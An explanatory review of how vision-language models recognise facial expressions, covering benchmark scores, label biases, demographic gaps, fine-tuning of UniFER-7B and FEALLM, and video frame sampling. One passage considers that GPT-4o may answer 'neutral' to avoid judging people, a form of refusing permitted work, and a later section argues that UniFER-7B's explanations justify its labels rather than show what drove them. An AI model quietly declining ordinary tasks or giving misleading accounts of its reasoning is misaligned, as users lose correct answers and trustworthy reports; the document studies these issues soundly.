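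FaceReader scored 15 per cent on CREMA-D, below the 17 per cent expected from guessing among six emotions. Its F1 score for happiness was 27 out of 100, while every other system scored at least 62. The researchers attributed this to overspecialisation in controlled pictures, and they chose the two video sets partly because FaceReader's developer hadn't used them. Face detection was unlikely to be the problem, since even an old and simple detector missed only about 0.2 per cent of the faces. But the researchers had joined all the clips into one long file for FaceReader, and an error in matching its output to the clips would also push the score towards chance.

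The VLMs trailed the conventional networks by 21 to 25 points on the stills and by 8 to 12 on the videos. Of the five VLMs, only FaceLLM, which was trained specifically on faces, correctly identified any fearful faces in either set of stills. All five are much weaker than GPT-4o, which beat an older version of FaceReader on WSEFEP in a 2025 study by Kramer that Salas-Cáceres and colleagues cite.

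Their experiment also shows that a prompt's wording can greatly affect accuracy. They tried five wordings on each VLM. Three of these listed the same seven emotions and asked for a one-word answer, yet on RAVDESS PaliGemma 1 scored 30 per cent with one of the three and 49 per cent with another. BLIP-2 averaged 11 per cent across the four sets with its first prompt and 32 per cent with its second. No wording was best for every model. The table above uses each VLM's best prompt for each set, which is somewhat generous, because a user without the correct labels could not tell which prompt was best.

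### Photographs from the web and from films

People also find less controlled pictures harder. *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* (Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers, 2021) found that human raters chose "neutral" much more often for such pictures, gave the expected label less often for most emotions, and called disgusted faces angry more often than disgusted. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues report that FaceReader 8's accuracy in the same study fell from as much as 97 per cent on standardised pictures to 31 per cent on film stills. A model that scores 60 per cent on in-the-wild photographs may therefore be closer to human performance than it seems, but confirming this would require testing people on the same photographs.

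*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced FERBench, the largest comparison of VLMs on such photographs. It contains 11,072 images from the test portions of four datasets. RAF-DB and AffectNet consist of pictures from the internet, FERPlus of small greyscale faces, and SFEW 2.0 of film stills. All 20 models received the same instructions, which told them to act as an expert in facial expressions and listed the permitted labels. They ran at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most probable token at each step.

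The table shows accuracy in per cent for seven of the 20.

| Model | RAF-DB | FERPlus | AffectNet | SFEW 2.0 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.98 | 68.32 | 48.30 | 47.10 | 61.55 |
| LLaVA-Next-34B | 77.93 | 71.26 | 40.80 | 48.03 | 61.20 |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.05 | 66.72 | 46.15 | 47.80 | 60.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.75 | 57.99 | 50.53 | 43.85 | 57.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.10 | 69.16 | 34.28 | 44.32 | 54.74 |
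| GPT-5 | 23.08 | 35.07 | 13.30 | 18.33 | 23.23 |
| GPT-4o | 22.88 | 34.59 | 12.73 | 19.49 | 22.86 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall score, but four models finished within one point of one another, and their order depends on how the datasets are weighted. The overall score counts every image equally, so larger datasets affect it more. AffectNet supplies 4,000 of the images. RAF-DB supplies 3,068, according to *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026). SFEW 2.0 supplies only about 430, a figure inferred from the published scores. If each dataset counted equally, LLaVA-Next-34B would lead with 59.5 per cent to Gemini's 59.2.

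Larger models weren't reliably better. InternVL3 scored 60.59 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 57.79 per cent with 78 billion. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the four datasets. Scores varied far more between emotions than between the leading models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 82 for happiness, 43 for fear and 9 for contempt.

### Why GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored 23 per cent

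The two OpenAI models scored lowest on FERBench by a wide margin. The next-lowest model, an old 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, scored 44 per cent. GPT-4o scored 63 points lower on FERBench than the 86 per cent it had scored on NimStim. In-the-wild photographs are harder to label, but the added difficulty seems too small to explain that drop, since other models still scored near 60 per cent.

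*Describe Your Facial Expressions by Linking Image Encoders and Large Language Models* (2026) describes AffectNet's test set as having 500 images for each of eight expressions. A program that answered "neutral" every time would get 500 of the 4,000 right, or 12.5 per cent. GPT-4o scored 12.73 per cent, or 509 correct answers, and GPT-5 scored 13.30 per cent, or 532.

The scores for individual emotions fit the same pattern. GPT-4o got 37.06 for neutral faces and no more than 2.22 for anything else. Zhang and colleagues call these figures accuracy in their text, but they must be F1 scores, because a model that found only 37 per cent of the neutral faces and almost none of the others could not have reached 22.86 per cent overall. Now suppose GPT-4o had answered "neutral" for every image. Its recall for neutral faces would be 1, and its precision would equal its overall accuracy, so its F1 would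 be

2 × 0.2286 × 1 / (0.2286 + 1) = 0.372

That is almost exactly the published 37.06. GPT-4o evidently gave the same answer almost every time. GPT-5 varied its answers a little more, with an F1 of 16 for happiness.

Zhang and colleagues examined the responses and concluded that the models fell back on "neutral" because they couldn't get enough information from blurry faces. Image quality is a problem in these datasets. FERPlus, for instance, reuses the pictures from an older set, FER-2013, which are only 48 pixels square. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ActFER* that even zooming in on part of a face can do harm when the image is poor. Small pictures may also reduce accuracy more in one company's system than in another's, since some systems enlarge them before encoding and others don't.

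But blur can't easily explain the whole result. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 73 per cent of the RAF-DB images correctly, so most of them clearly contain enough information for a VLM. If GPT-4o had failed only on the blurred images, it should have scored well above the level of a constant answer. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family, also did better on everyday material. When Zhang and Fu (2025), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Facial Emotion Annotation with Large Language Models*, had it label video frames of daily life, its precision averaged about 50 per cent over seven emotions, far more than a model that always gave the same answer could have reached.

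Another possible explanation is a fault in sending the images or reading the answers. The industry research site AIMultiple had a similar problem when it tested VLMs on 70 photographs. In an early run, it reached some models directly through their developers and others through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. All the models it reached directly scored between 51 and 63 per cent, while all those it reached through OpenRouter scored between 7 and 21 per cent. The scores were normal in a later run that used only OpenRouter, so the models themselves had not caused the low scores.

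AIMultiple then repeated the test without the photographs. Eight of the 12 models scored within a point of chance, and seven of those each gave a single label for all 70 missing pictures. GPT-4o's results on FERBench look very similar. The resemblance doesn't prove that the images failed to arrive, because Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's official interface and report comments about blurry faces in the responses, though badly degraded images could also produce such comments. The software that extracts labels from replies can also fail, and several other models in FERBench ignored the required answer format. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a score depends on how researchers read the answer, for example from the typed word or from the probabilities behind it.

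The third possibility is that training made the models reluctant to judge the people in the pictures. OpenAI restricts some kinds of answers about people, and when a prompt permits only eight labels, "neutral" is the closest a model can come to declining. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the NimStim result, unless the reluctance depends on the prompt's wording or changed between versions of GPT-4o. The reluctance also can't be a general feature of OpenAI's models, since o4-mini labelled 69 per cent of AIMultiple's photographs correctly in January 2026.

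Nothing published so far settles which of these happened, and more than one may have contributed. Two inexpensive tests would narrow it down. One is to run the NimStim photographs through FERBench's software, and the other is to run FERBench on GPT-4o without the images. If the NimStim score fell far below 86 per cent, the prompt or the software would be the likely cause. If GPT-4o still scored 23 per cent without the images, its original answers probably depended very little on them. Until someone runs these tests, the 23 per cent is poor evidence of how well GPT-4o or GPT-5 can recognise an expression.

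### Comparison with classifiers trained on faces

A conventional classifier still assigns the standard expression labels more accurately than a general-purpose VLM. *LaCoVL-FER* (2026) describes one that scores 93.61 per cent on RAF-DB, 91.79 on FERPlus and 64.75 on the eight-label version of AffectNet. The best VLM scores in FERBench on those datasets are 14 to 20 points lower, at 78.68, 72.29 and 50.53, and they come from three different models.

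The system is built on CLIP's image encoder, the type many VLMs use. So a caption-trained encoder can be a good starting point for recognising expressions, at least if researchers add information about facial landmarks and train the system on labelled faces.

The comparison favours the classifier, though, because it learned from thousands of other pictures in the same datasets, with labels from the same annotators. If those annotators tended to call a slightly downturned mouth "sad", the classifier could learn this habit, while a zero-shot VLM would have to guess it from the word "sad". Training on expression data can also help VLMs. Zhang and colleagues used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's FERBench score from 53.78 to 68.84 per cent.

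The same caution applies to the larger gap in *Evaluating Open-Source Vision Language Models for Facial Emotion Recognition* (Mulukutla, Pavarala and colleagues, 2025). On FER-2013, two conventional networks, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50, scored 86.44 and 85.72 per cent. CLIP, used without a language model, scored 64.07 per cent, and the small VLM Phi-3.5 Vision scored 51.66 per cent. The conventional networks had trained on the dataset for 30 and 60 passes, while CLIP and Phi-3.5 Vision had not trained on it at all.

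Mulukutla and colleagues also sharpened the 48-pixel faces with a restoration program called GFPGAN and removed the most distorted or obscured ones. An earlier network that they cite reached only 70.14 per cent on FER-2013, so the cleaned set may well be easier than the original. Restoration programs also fill in plausible detail, which risks changing small features that matter to the label, such as whether the eyelids are tense.

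Testing a classifier on photographs from a different dataset removes the advantage of having trained on similar ones. *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) tested five released classifiers on 2,052 posed photographs of adults from a database called FACES. One of them, QCS, has a published accuracy of 67.94 per cent on AffectNet with seven labels, the dataset it trained on. It scored 92.0 per cent on the young adults in FACES. These photographs were so much easier to label that QCS did better on them despite not having trained on them.

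QCS fell to 78.2 per cent on people aged 69 to 80. All five classifiers lost 11.7 to 15.2 points on the older group, and human raters lost 8.6, so the difficulty lay partly in the photographs and partly in the models. The NimStim study found no differences by sex or race, but Wang's result is a good reason not to assume the same for age.

*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026), an audit of five models on photographs of children, found that scores typically varied less between models than between datasets. It also reports that current classifiers score between 44 and 68 per cent on the 4,000 AffectNet pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no special training, scored within that range in FERBench, at 50.53 per cent. So the gap between GPT-4o's 86 per cent on NimStim and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 48 per cent on AffectNet may be due more to the photographs than to the models.

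### Models released in 2026

Research on expressions is well behind the models people now use. The newest general-purpose models in FERBench date from 2025, and the robustness study, released in August 2026, also used VLMs from 2025 or earlier. AIMultiple's test, also from August, covers newer models, but it is small and comes from a commercial site.

The site showed 12 models the same 70 photographs, ten for each of seven emotions, and repeated every request five times. It shuffled the list of labels for each request so that a model couldn't score higher by favouring one position. Scores ranged from 51 to 67 per cent. Gemini 3.7 Flash came first, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 64 per cent, Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.8 Max each scored 63, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 53.

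With so few photographs, a score of 67 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. After correcting for the number of comparisons, AIMultiple found no statistically significant difference between any two models. When it repeated the whole test, nine of the 12 models changed rank. The best score was no higher than o4-mini's in January, but a test this small could easily miss an improvement of several points.

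The differences between emotions were larger. The models labelled 89 per cent of the happy faces correctly, 38 per cent of the fearful ones and 22 per cent of the angry ones, though each figure depends on only ten photographs. Some of those photographs may have the wrong label. All 12 models disagreed with the label on five of the 70, and for one supposedly angry face, 59 of the 60 answers were "sad". The models could all be making the same mistake because they learned from similar data, but it is at least as likely that most people would also call that face sad.

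## Why some expressions are missed and what training changes

Models score poorly on the same emotions in nearly every test. On FERBench, LLaVA-Next-34B had an F1 score of 86 out of 100 for happiness, 3 for fear and 0.4 for contempt. Only two of the 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored above 10 for contempt, and the higher score, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 20. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training data, which contain far more happy faces than contemptuous ones. Models may also rely on features that merely tend to accompany an emotion, such as visible teeth, and they may read some groups of people less accurately than others.

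Fear probably needs a separate explanation. On the posed NimStim photographs, all three models often mistook fearful faces for surprised ones. Both expressions usually involve raised eyebrows, wide eyes and an open mouth, and they differ mainly in whether the brows pull together and the lips stretch sideways. Rarity can't easily explain why the models mistook fear for surprise rather than the reverse, because the two can be almost equally rare in training data. Of the 359,189 labelled faces that Zhang and colleagues assembled for training, 4.1 per cent show fear and 4.3 per cent show surprise.

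The error doesn't always go in that direction, either. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) tested models on video clips from the MAFW dataset. Qwen2.5-VL mistook 5 of 45 fearful clips for surprised ones and 8 of 45 surprised clips for fearful ones.

### Rare words and rare faces

Most developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't count how many contemptuous faces a model has learned from. Agarwal and colleagues instead used the frequency of each emotion word in Google Books as a proxy. They reason that VLMs learn about images from the accompanying text, so an emotion people seldom write about will appear in few captions and be weakly represented in the model.

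They compared these frequencies with F1 scores for the 11 emotions in MAFW, using 45 clips of each so that a model couldn't gain by favouring a common one. The correlation with English word frequency was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL, where 1 would mean the points lie on a straight line. With Chinese word frequencies, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.75. These correlations are high, but each is based on only 11 points. With so few, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.37 to 0.94.

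Word frequency is also only a proxy for the models' training data. The counts come from books rather than image captions, and many uses of an emotion word have nothing to do with a face, as in "neutral country" or "fear of inflation". Common emotions may also be easier to see. A smile is a large and distinctive movement, whereas contempt may show only as a slight tightening at one corner of the mouth, and helplessness has no standard expression. If so, word frequency and F1 would correlate even if the training data had been balanced. Agarwal and colleagues describe the measure as correlative and non-causal.

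Two conventional video classifiers in the same study had similar difficulties. MAE-DFER scored 0.70 for happiness and 0.18 for contempt, and HiCMAE scored 0.69 and 0.27. Neither uses a language model, so the frequency of words in books can't have affected them directly. Their training on an unbalanced set of MAFW clips could explain the pattern, as could the difficulty of the expressions themselves.

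A further argument concerns the direction of the errors. If two emotions merely look alike, a model should mistake each for the other about equally often. Agarwal and colleagues measure the difference with an asymmetry index:

Δ(r, c) = f(r → c) − f(c → r)

Here f(r → c) is the share of clips of the rare emotion r that the model labels as the common emotion c, and f(c → r) is the reverse. Qwen2.5-VL labeled 26 of 45 contemptuous clips neutral and one neutral clip contemptuous, so Δ = 0.58 − 0.02 = 0.56. For anger and disgust, which do look alike, Δ was only 0.02.

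The table shows the results for each emotion. "After training" refers to the balanced fine-tuning that Agarwal and colleagues tried next.

| Emotion | Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 | Qwen2.5-VL, F1 | Qwen: correct, of 45 | Qwen: called neutral, of 45 | Qwen after training, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.60 | 0.54 | 21 | 18 | 0.59 |
| Sadness | 0.53 | 0.46 | 28 | 8 | 0.48 |
| Fear | 0.59 | 0.41 | 18 | 1 | 0.43 |
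| Anger | 0.54 | 0.35 | 14 | 9 | 0.36 |
| Neutral | 0.27 | 0.25 | 29 | 29 | 0.29 |
| Surprise | 0.44 | 0.22 | 7 | 13 | 0.33 |
| Disgust | 0.21 | 0.20 | 10 | 16 | 0.28 |
| Contempt | 0.33 | 0.10 | 3 | 26 | 0.19 |
| Anxiety | 0.26 | 0.10 | 3 | 19 | 0.19 |
| Disappointment | 0.26 | 0.07 | 2 | 26 | 0.04 |
| Helplessness | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0 | 25 | 0.28 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models mislabel rare emotions as common ones, but happiness, a common emotion, follows the same pattern. Qwen2.5-VL labelled 18 happy clips neutral and one neutral clip happy, which gives a Δ of 0.38, the same as for anxiety. A simpler explanation is that the model answers "neutral" whenever it detects no clear expression. A faint smile is easier to mistake for a neutral face than a neutral face is for a smile, so the errors would run mostly one way even if rarity had no effect.

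The errors in which the model answered "sadness" fit the rarity explanation better. The model called 12 disappointed clips sad and only two sad clips disappointed. But disappointment is arguably a kind of sadness, so the model may have just used the broader word, which would also explain why the reverse error was rare.

Balanced fine-tuning is a more direct test. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on about 1,500 MAFW clips, divided equally among the emotions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The model's accuracy on test clips rose from 27 to 33 per cent, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.245 to 0.315. Scores improved for ten of the 11 emotions according to the paper's table, though its text gives the number as eight.

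Training partly replaced one bias with another. "Neutral" answers fell from 190 to about 59, but "helplessness" answers rose from 2 to 117, of which 23 were correct. Applying that label to 117 clips at random would get about 11 right, so the model had learned a little about helplessness. Correct answers for contempt rose from three to six.

The experiment shows that Qwen2.5-VL's preference for certain labels was part of the problem, and that its vectors contained some usable information about emotions it had been missing. It doesn't show that balancing the clips across emotions caused the improvement, because the comparison was with the model before this training. Training on 1,500 clips in their natural proportions might also have helped, by teaching the model how MAFW's annotators use the labels.

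### Visible teeth

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but is not what the label means. In *Reading Smiles*, Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025) examined whether visible teeth are such a shortcut. They took 3,500 AffectNet photographs, 500 for each of seven emotions, and had an annotator mark which ones showed teeth. Teeth were visible in 76 per cent of the happy faces and 22 per cent of the neutral ones, but also in 66 per cent of the fearful ones. The researchers then tested ten VLMs and a conventional classifier, ViT-FER.

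The most accurate model labelled 52.6 per cent of the photographs correctly. It is identified as GPT-4o in the main text but as GPT-4o mini in the appendix. Either way, the score is further reason to doubt the 12.7 per cent that GPT-4o got on AffectNet in FERBench, although the prompt here had one fewer label and told the model not to refuse.

Nearly all the models did worse when no teeth were visible. The GPT model's recall, averaged over the seven emotions, fell from 56 per cent with teeth to 45 per cent without, and ViT-FER's fell from 46 to 39 per cent. A face with bared teeth often has a stronger expression, which is easier for anyone to read, so this gap alone isn't evidence of a shortcut. In *Toronto Ethnically Diverse face database*, human raters correctly identified 90 per cent of happy faces with open mouths and 80 per cent with closed mouths.

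Tsangko and colleagues also asked the GPT model to report whether teeth were visible. Among the faces where it reported teeth that the annotator hadn't seen, it labelled most as happy, including every surprised face, and its average recall was only 33 per cent. They infer that the model treats teeth as evidence of a smile and a smile as evidence of happiness.

The order could just as well be the reverse. The required answer format put the emotion before the teeth, so the model had already written "Happiness" when it reached the question about teeth. It may have reported teeth because happy people usually show them. The prompt's one worked example, a happy face with fully visible teeth and raised eyebrows, could also have suggested the connection.

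The same example in the prompt complicates another result from Tsangko and colleagues, who fitted a linear regression to see which reported features predicted the model's ratings of valence, on a scale from −1 to 1. The features explained 72 per cent of the variation in the ratings. Raised eyebrows had the largest positive coefficient, at 0.64, compared with 0.08 for visible teeth. Raised eyebrows are at least as typical of surprise and fear as of pleasure, but the prompt's example paired them with a valence of 0.85.

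The regression relates some of the model's answers to others, so it shows that the answers are consistent but not which parts of the photograph produced them. The model's reports also weren't very accurate, agreeing with the annotator about teeth in only 69 per cent of cases. A better test would be to edit the teeth out of a photograph and leave the rest of the face unchanged. If the label changed from happy to neutral, the teeth would have caused the difference.

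### Apparent ethnicity, gender and age

The NimStim study found no differences by sex or race, but several other studies have looked for them with a harder task, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. It has 36 photographs of only the area around a person's eyes, each with four words for a thought or feeling to choose from. Guessing would get about nine right. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, Elyoseph, Refoua and colleagues (2024) gave the test twice to ChatGPT-4, which scored 26 and 27, close to the general population's average of 26.2. Google's Bard scored 10 and 12. ChatGPT-4 made a similar number of mistakes on male and female faces.

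All the faces in the original test are White, and its photographs and answers are so widely available that a model could have learned them in training. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2024) addressed both problems by adding the Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which Kim, Kaduthodil and colleagues published in April 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023.

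GPT-4o was more accurate than 400 human participants on the new test when the pictures were upright. But it was more accurate for White faces than for other faces, while the human participants showed no significant difference. Strachan and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4o 200 times in each orientation, which makes its score precise for these pictures but adds no new faces. Its errors were very consistent, so a few pictures that it always got wrong could account for much of the gap between White and other faces. The human results make it less likely that those pictures were harder in general.

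When the pictures were upside down, people's accuracy fell but stayed above chance, while GPT-4o's fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. People who misjudged a "threatening" face tended to choose "angry" whether the face was upright or inverted. GPT-4o's wrong answer was "angry" for upright faces but "scared" for inverted ones, the word people were least likely to choose by mistake. A model that scores above the human average on upright faces therefore may not process faces as people do, and it makes sense to turn a rotated photograph upright before uploading it.

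A study of ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus reached a different conclusion about ethnicity. According to a summary in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the study used White, Black and Korean faces, and ChatGPT-4o scored well above the human average with consistent accuracy across the three groups. But the test is too short for a consistent result to rule out a moderate difference between groups. The version with Black faces, developed by Handley, Kubota and colleagues (2019), has 36 pictures, like the original. If a model gets about 80 per cent right on one 36-picture version, its score on another has to differ by roughly 18 percentage points to be statistically significant.

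There is also some doubt about what the eyes test measures. Its creators cut the original photographs from magazines with no record of what the people felt, so the correct word reflects what judges saw in the eyes. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* reports that the items worked together poorly as a measure in nine large samples. So a high score shows that a model often picks the expected word, which may depend on vocabulary as well as on reading faces.

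Systems built for emotion recognition can also be more accurate for some racial or ethnic groups than for others. *MetaEmo* (2026) reports that its system was correct for 89.6 per cent of the acted CREMA-D clips with White actors, 84.7 per cent with African American actors, 83.3 per cent with Hispanic actors and 81.2 per cent with Asian actors. White actors appear in more of the clips, so the system had more of their faces to learn from. The groups may also have differed in how strongly they performed the emotions.

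Newer audits try to separate these possibilities. *Comparing Human and VLM Emotion Ratings on AI-Generated Facial Stimuli* (Tae, Park and Choi, 2026) compared five VLMs' ratings of 1,440 generated faces with ratings from 1,000 people. The faces were balanced by race, gender and emotion, though the image generator may itself draw an angry Black face differently from an angry White one. *Seeing Race, Feeling Bias* (Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues) compared text, images and combinations of the two. That matters because a VLM could learn a stereotype, such as the trope of the angry Black woman, entirely from text and then apply it to a photograph.

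The evidence on race is mixed. The evidence on gender shows little difference for upright faces beyond a small advantage for female ones, which Strachan and colleagues also found in people. The clearest loss is with age. All five conventional classifiers in Wang's study of the FACES photographs did worse on older adults, though the size of the loss could be different in a VLM.

### Training a VLM on labelled faces

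UniFER-7B shows how much specialised training can improve a VLM. Zhang and colleagues built it from the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training it first on written examples and then by rewarding correct answers.

For the first stage, they needed photographs with an explanation of the expression as well as a label. Nobody had written hundreds of thousands of such explanations, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate them. They gave Gemini each photograph, its correct label and some rules about typical signs, such as frowning and downturned mouth corners for anger, and asked it to reason backwards from the label. They then discarded explanations that had the wrong format, reached an answer other than the correct label, or described the image as too blurry, which left 229,394 examples.

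Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned to reproduce these texts through supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make each token of the example more probable given the photograph, the question and the tokens before it.

The second stage used the full set of 359,189 labelled photographs and no example explanations. For each photograph, the model wrote several answers of its own. An answer got one point if its label matched the correct one and another if it put its reasoning and its label between the required markers. The training method, called group relative policy optimisation, compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same photograph:

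Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Two other terms limit how much the model can change in one step.

Suppose a photograph is labeled "contempt" and the model writes four correctly formatted answers: "neutral", "neutral", "contempt" and "happiness". The rewards are 1, 1, 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. "Contempt" has an advantage of (2 − 1.25) / 0.43 = 1.7, and the other three answers have −0.6 each. The model becomes more likely to answer "contempt" for this face and others like it.

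If all four answers are "neutral", every reward is 1, no answer is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the photograph. Reinforcement learning of this kind can therefore strengthen a label that the model occasionally gets right, but it cannot teach a label that the model never tries, so for an emotion like contempt, the supervised stage has to come first.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers after each stage, with the best score among the 20 general-purpose models in FERBench for comparison.

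| Dataset | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After supervised stage | After both stages | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 62.68 | 86.83 | 88.72 | 78.68 |
| FERPlus | 67.53 | 74.14 | 76.49 | 72.29 |
| AffectNet | 35.68 | 47.18 | 48.50 | 50.53 |
| SFEW 2.0 | 44.55 | 51.51 | 52.67 | 48.03 |
| Overall | 53.78 | 67.03 | 68.84 | 61.55 |

After training, a model with 7 billion parameters scored higher overall than Gemini 2.5 Flash and beat the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL by 14 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro remained slightly ahead on AffectNet. The supervised stage accounted for 13.25 points of the improvement and reinforcement learning for 1.81.

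The average F1 score over the eight emotions rose from 39.76 to 55.32. (Elsewhere the paper gives the starting value as 35.34, which is the same total divided by nine, presumably because the software counted unusable replies as a ninth category.) UniFER-7B beat the original model on only six of the eight emotions. Its training data were unbalanced, with happiness making up 41 per cent of the labels and contempt 3.3 per cent.

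The gain on RAF-DB was 26 points, about three times the gain on FERPlus or SFEW 2.0. Zhang and colleagues took the test photographs only from the datasets' test portions. Their training photographs probably came from the other portions of the same datasets. If so, UniFER-7B had the same advantage as a conventional classifier, and some of the improvement may come from learning the annotators' labeling habits.

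It is also unclear whether the written reasoning helped, because Zhang and colleagues compared the model before training, after the first stage and after both stages, but not with a version trained on the labels alone. General training in reasoning doesn't seem to be enough. QVQ-72B, which its developers trained to reason at length, scored 47.18 per cent, compared with 48.19 per cent for the model it was built from.

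### Whether the explanations show what drove the answer

UniFER-7B's answers look like a careful inspection of the face. For one photograph of a sad man, it described the eyebrows, then the eyes, and then wrote "Oh, I see a very clear indicator here" about the downturned mouth. Zhang and colleagues call this an "aha moment" and say that the model shows the rationale behind its predictions.

UniFER-7B's training gives reason to doubt its explanations. Gemini was given the correct label before it wrote each example explanation, so the examples justify a given answer rather than record how anyone reached it. UniFER-7B learned to produce text that resembles these justifications. In the second stage, the reward depended only on the label and the format. An answer that described eyebrows incorrectly but ended in the right label could still receive the full reward, and training then made the whole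 answer more probable, including the mistaken description.

The answer about the sad man suggests that the model was imitating its training examples. It compares observations with "the provided guidelines" and goes through items such as lowered eyebrows, but the question shown in Zhang and colleagues' paper contains only a list of eight emotions and no guidelines. Gemini had received rules of this kind when it wrote the training examples, and UniFER-7B apparently learned to mention them even when its prompt doesn't include them. The "aha" may also come from those examples.

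The reasoning could still affect the label because it comes first. A sentence about a downturned mouth could make "sadness" more likely whether or not the mouth turns down. Researchers could test this by changing a sentence in the explanation and checking whether the label changes. They could also alter the mouth in the photograph and check whether the description changes too. Until someone runs these tests, the explanation is poor evidence of what the model relied on, though users can check its claims about the face against the photograph.

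### Linking expressions to muscle movements

An explanation is easier to check when it refers to action units. *FEALLM* (2025) trained a VLM of the same name on such explanations. Its developers chose 16,227 images from Aff-Wild2, a dataset in which experts had labelled both the emotion and 12 action units. They wanted human labels for both because automatic ones are less reliable. When people checked labels that GPT had filled in for an earlier dataset, 91 per cent of the emotion labels were correct, but the action unit labels had an average F1 of only 76.

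GPT-4o received each image with its labels and wrote a summary of the emotion, a description of the movements, and an explanation of how the movements indicate the emotion. As with UniFER-7B, the model writing the text was given the answer in advance, but experts supplied the movements it had to mention.

FEALLM's developers trained versions of the model on different combinations of these texts and tested them on 1,335 images of other people. The version trained only on the emotion summaries labelled 59.4 per cent of expressions correctly and detected no action units. Adding the descriptions of movements raised accuracy to 63.7 per cent, and adding the reasoning raised it to 67.4 per cent. These results are better evidence than UniFER-7B's that learning explanations can improve a model's labels, though the extra texts also gave the model more training on each image.

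The developers also changed the architecture of LLaVA-1.5, whose language model receives vectors from a late layer of the image encoder. Earlier layers tend to preserve more edges and textures, so FEALLM combines vectors from four of them with those from later layers. It also cuts the face into 16 overlapping regions and encodes them separately. LLaVA-1.5 trained on the same texts without these additions scored 60.0 per cent for expressions. So part of what a general-purpose VLM misses in a face may already be in the encoder but not reach the language model.

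These gains carried over only partly to other photographs. On RAF-DB, which it hadn't trained on, FEALLM scored 70.0 per cent, against 55.3 for the original LLaVA-1.5. On AffectNet it scored 41.9 per cent, against 39.7 for LLaVA-1.5 and 42.0 for InternVL2-8B, a general-purpose model with no special training on expressions. When the developers trained LLaVA-1.5 on their texts without changing its architecture, its AffectNet score fell to 36.0 per cent.

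FaceLLM was trained on faces in general, and it was the only VLM in the robustness study to recognise any posed fearful faces. This suggests that specialised training can make a model use a label that similar models do not use. Nobody has compared FaceLLM, FEALLM and UniFER-7B on the same photographs, so they cannot be reliably ranked.

Specialised models also have no consistent advantage on video. EmotionQwen, a VLM built for emotion tasks, had a macro-F1 of 0.26 on the MAFW clips, barely above Qwen2.5-VL's 0.245 and well below Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.38. *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, 2026), a broader benchmark of emotional understanding, found that specialised models such as R1-Omni could match general-purpose ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest recognition score on that benchmark was 39.3 per cent.

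## Expressions that unfold over time

A photograph of the woman at her retirement party cannot show whether she stopped smiling as soon as the photographer lowered the camera. A model could see this in a video, but only if it receives frames from the right moments. Most VLMs receive a video as still frames taken at regular intervals. They turn each frame into visual tokens, as they would a photograph, and process the tokens from all the frames in one sequence.

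Gemini samples video at one frame per second by default, according to Google's *Video understanding*. It adds a timestamp every second and uses 32 tokens per second for the soundtrack. The page lists 258 tokens per frame, or 66 at low resolution, while Google's guide to media resolution lists 70 for Gemini 3. At 70 tokens per frame, a face in a video gets a sixteenth of the tokens it would get in a photograph at Gemini 3's default setting.

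### What one frame per second misses

Suppose the woman's smile gives way to a look of worry for 0.3 seconds. The average number of frames that catch an expression is its length in seconds multiplied by the number of frames per second. At one frame per second, at most one frame can catch the worried look, and there is a 30 per cent chance that one does. At ten frames per second, three frames catch it.

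The table shows what this costs for a ten-second clip, not counting sound.

| Frames per second | Frames in the clip | Frames showing the worried look | Tokens at 70 per frame | Tokens at 258 per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 or 1 | 700 | 2,580 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 or 2 | 3,500 | 12,900 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 7,000 | 25,800 |
| 25 | 250 | 7 or 8 | 17,500 | 64,500 |

A single frame may not be enough, because it could catch the expression while it is still forming, and it can't show whether the expression is growing or fading. Sampling is certain to capture two frames of the expression only at about seven frames per second or more. But at ten frames per second and 70 tokens per frame, an hour-long interview would need 2.5 million tokens, too many for a model with a one-million-token context window.

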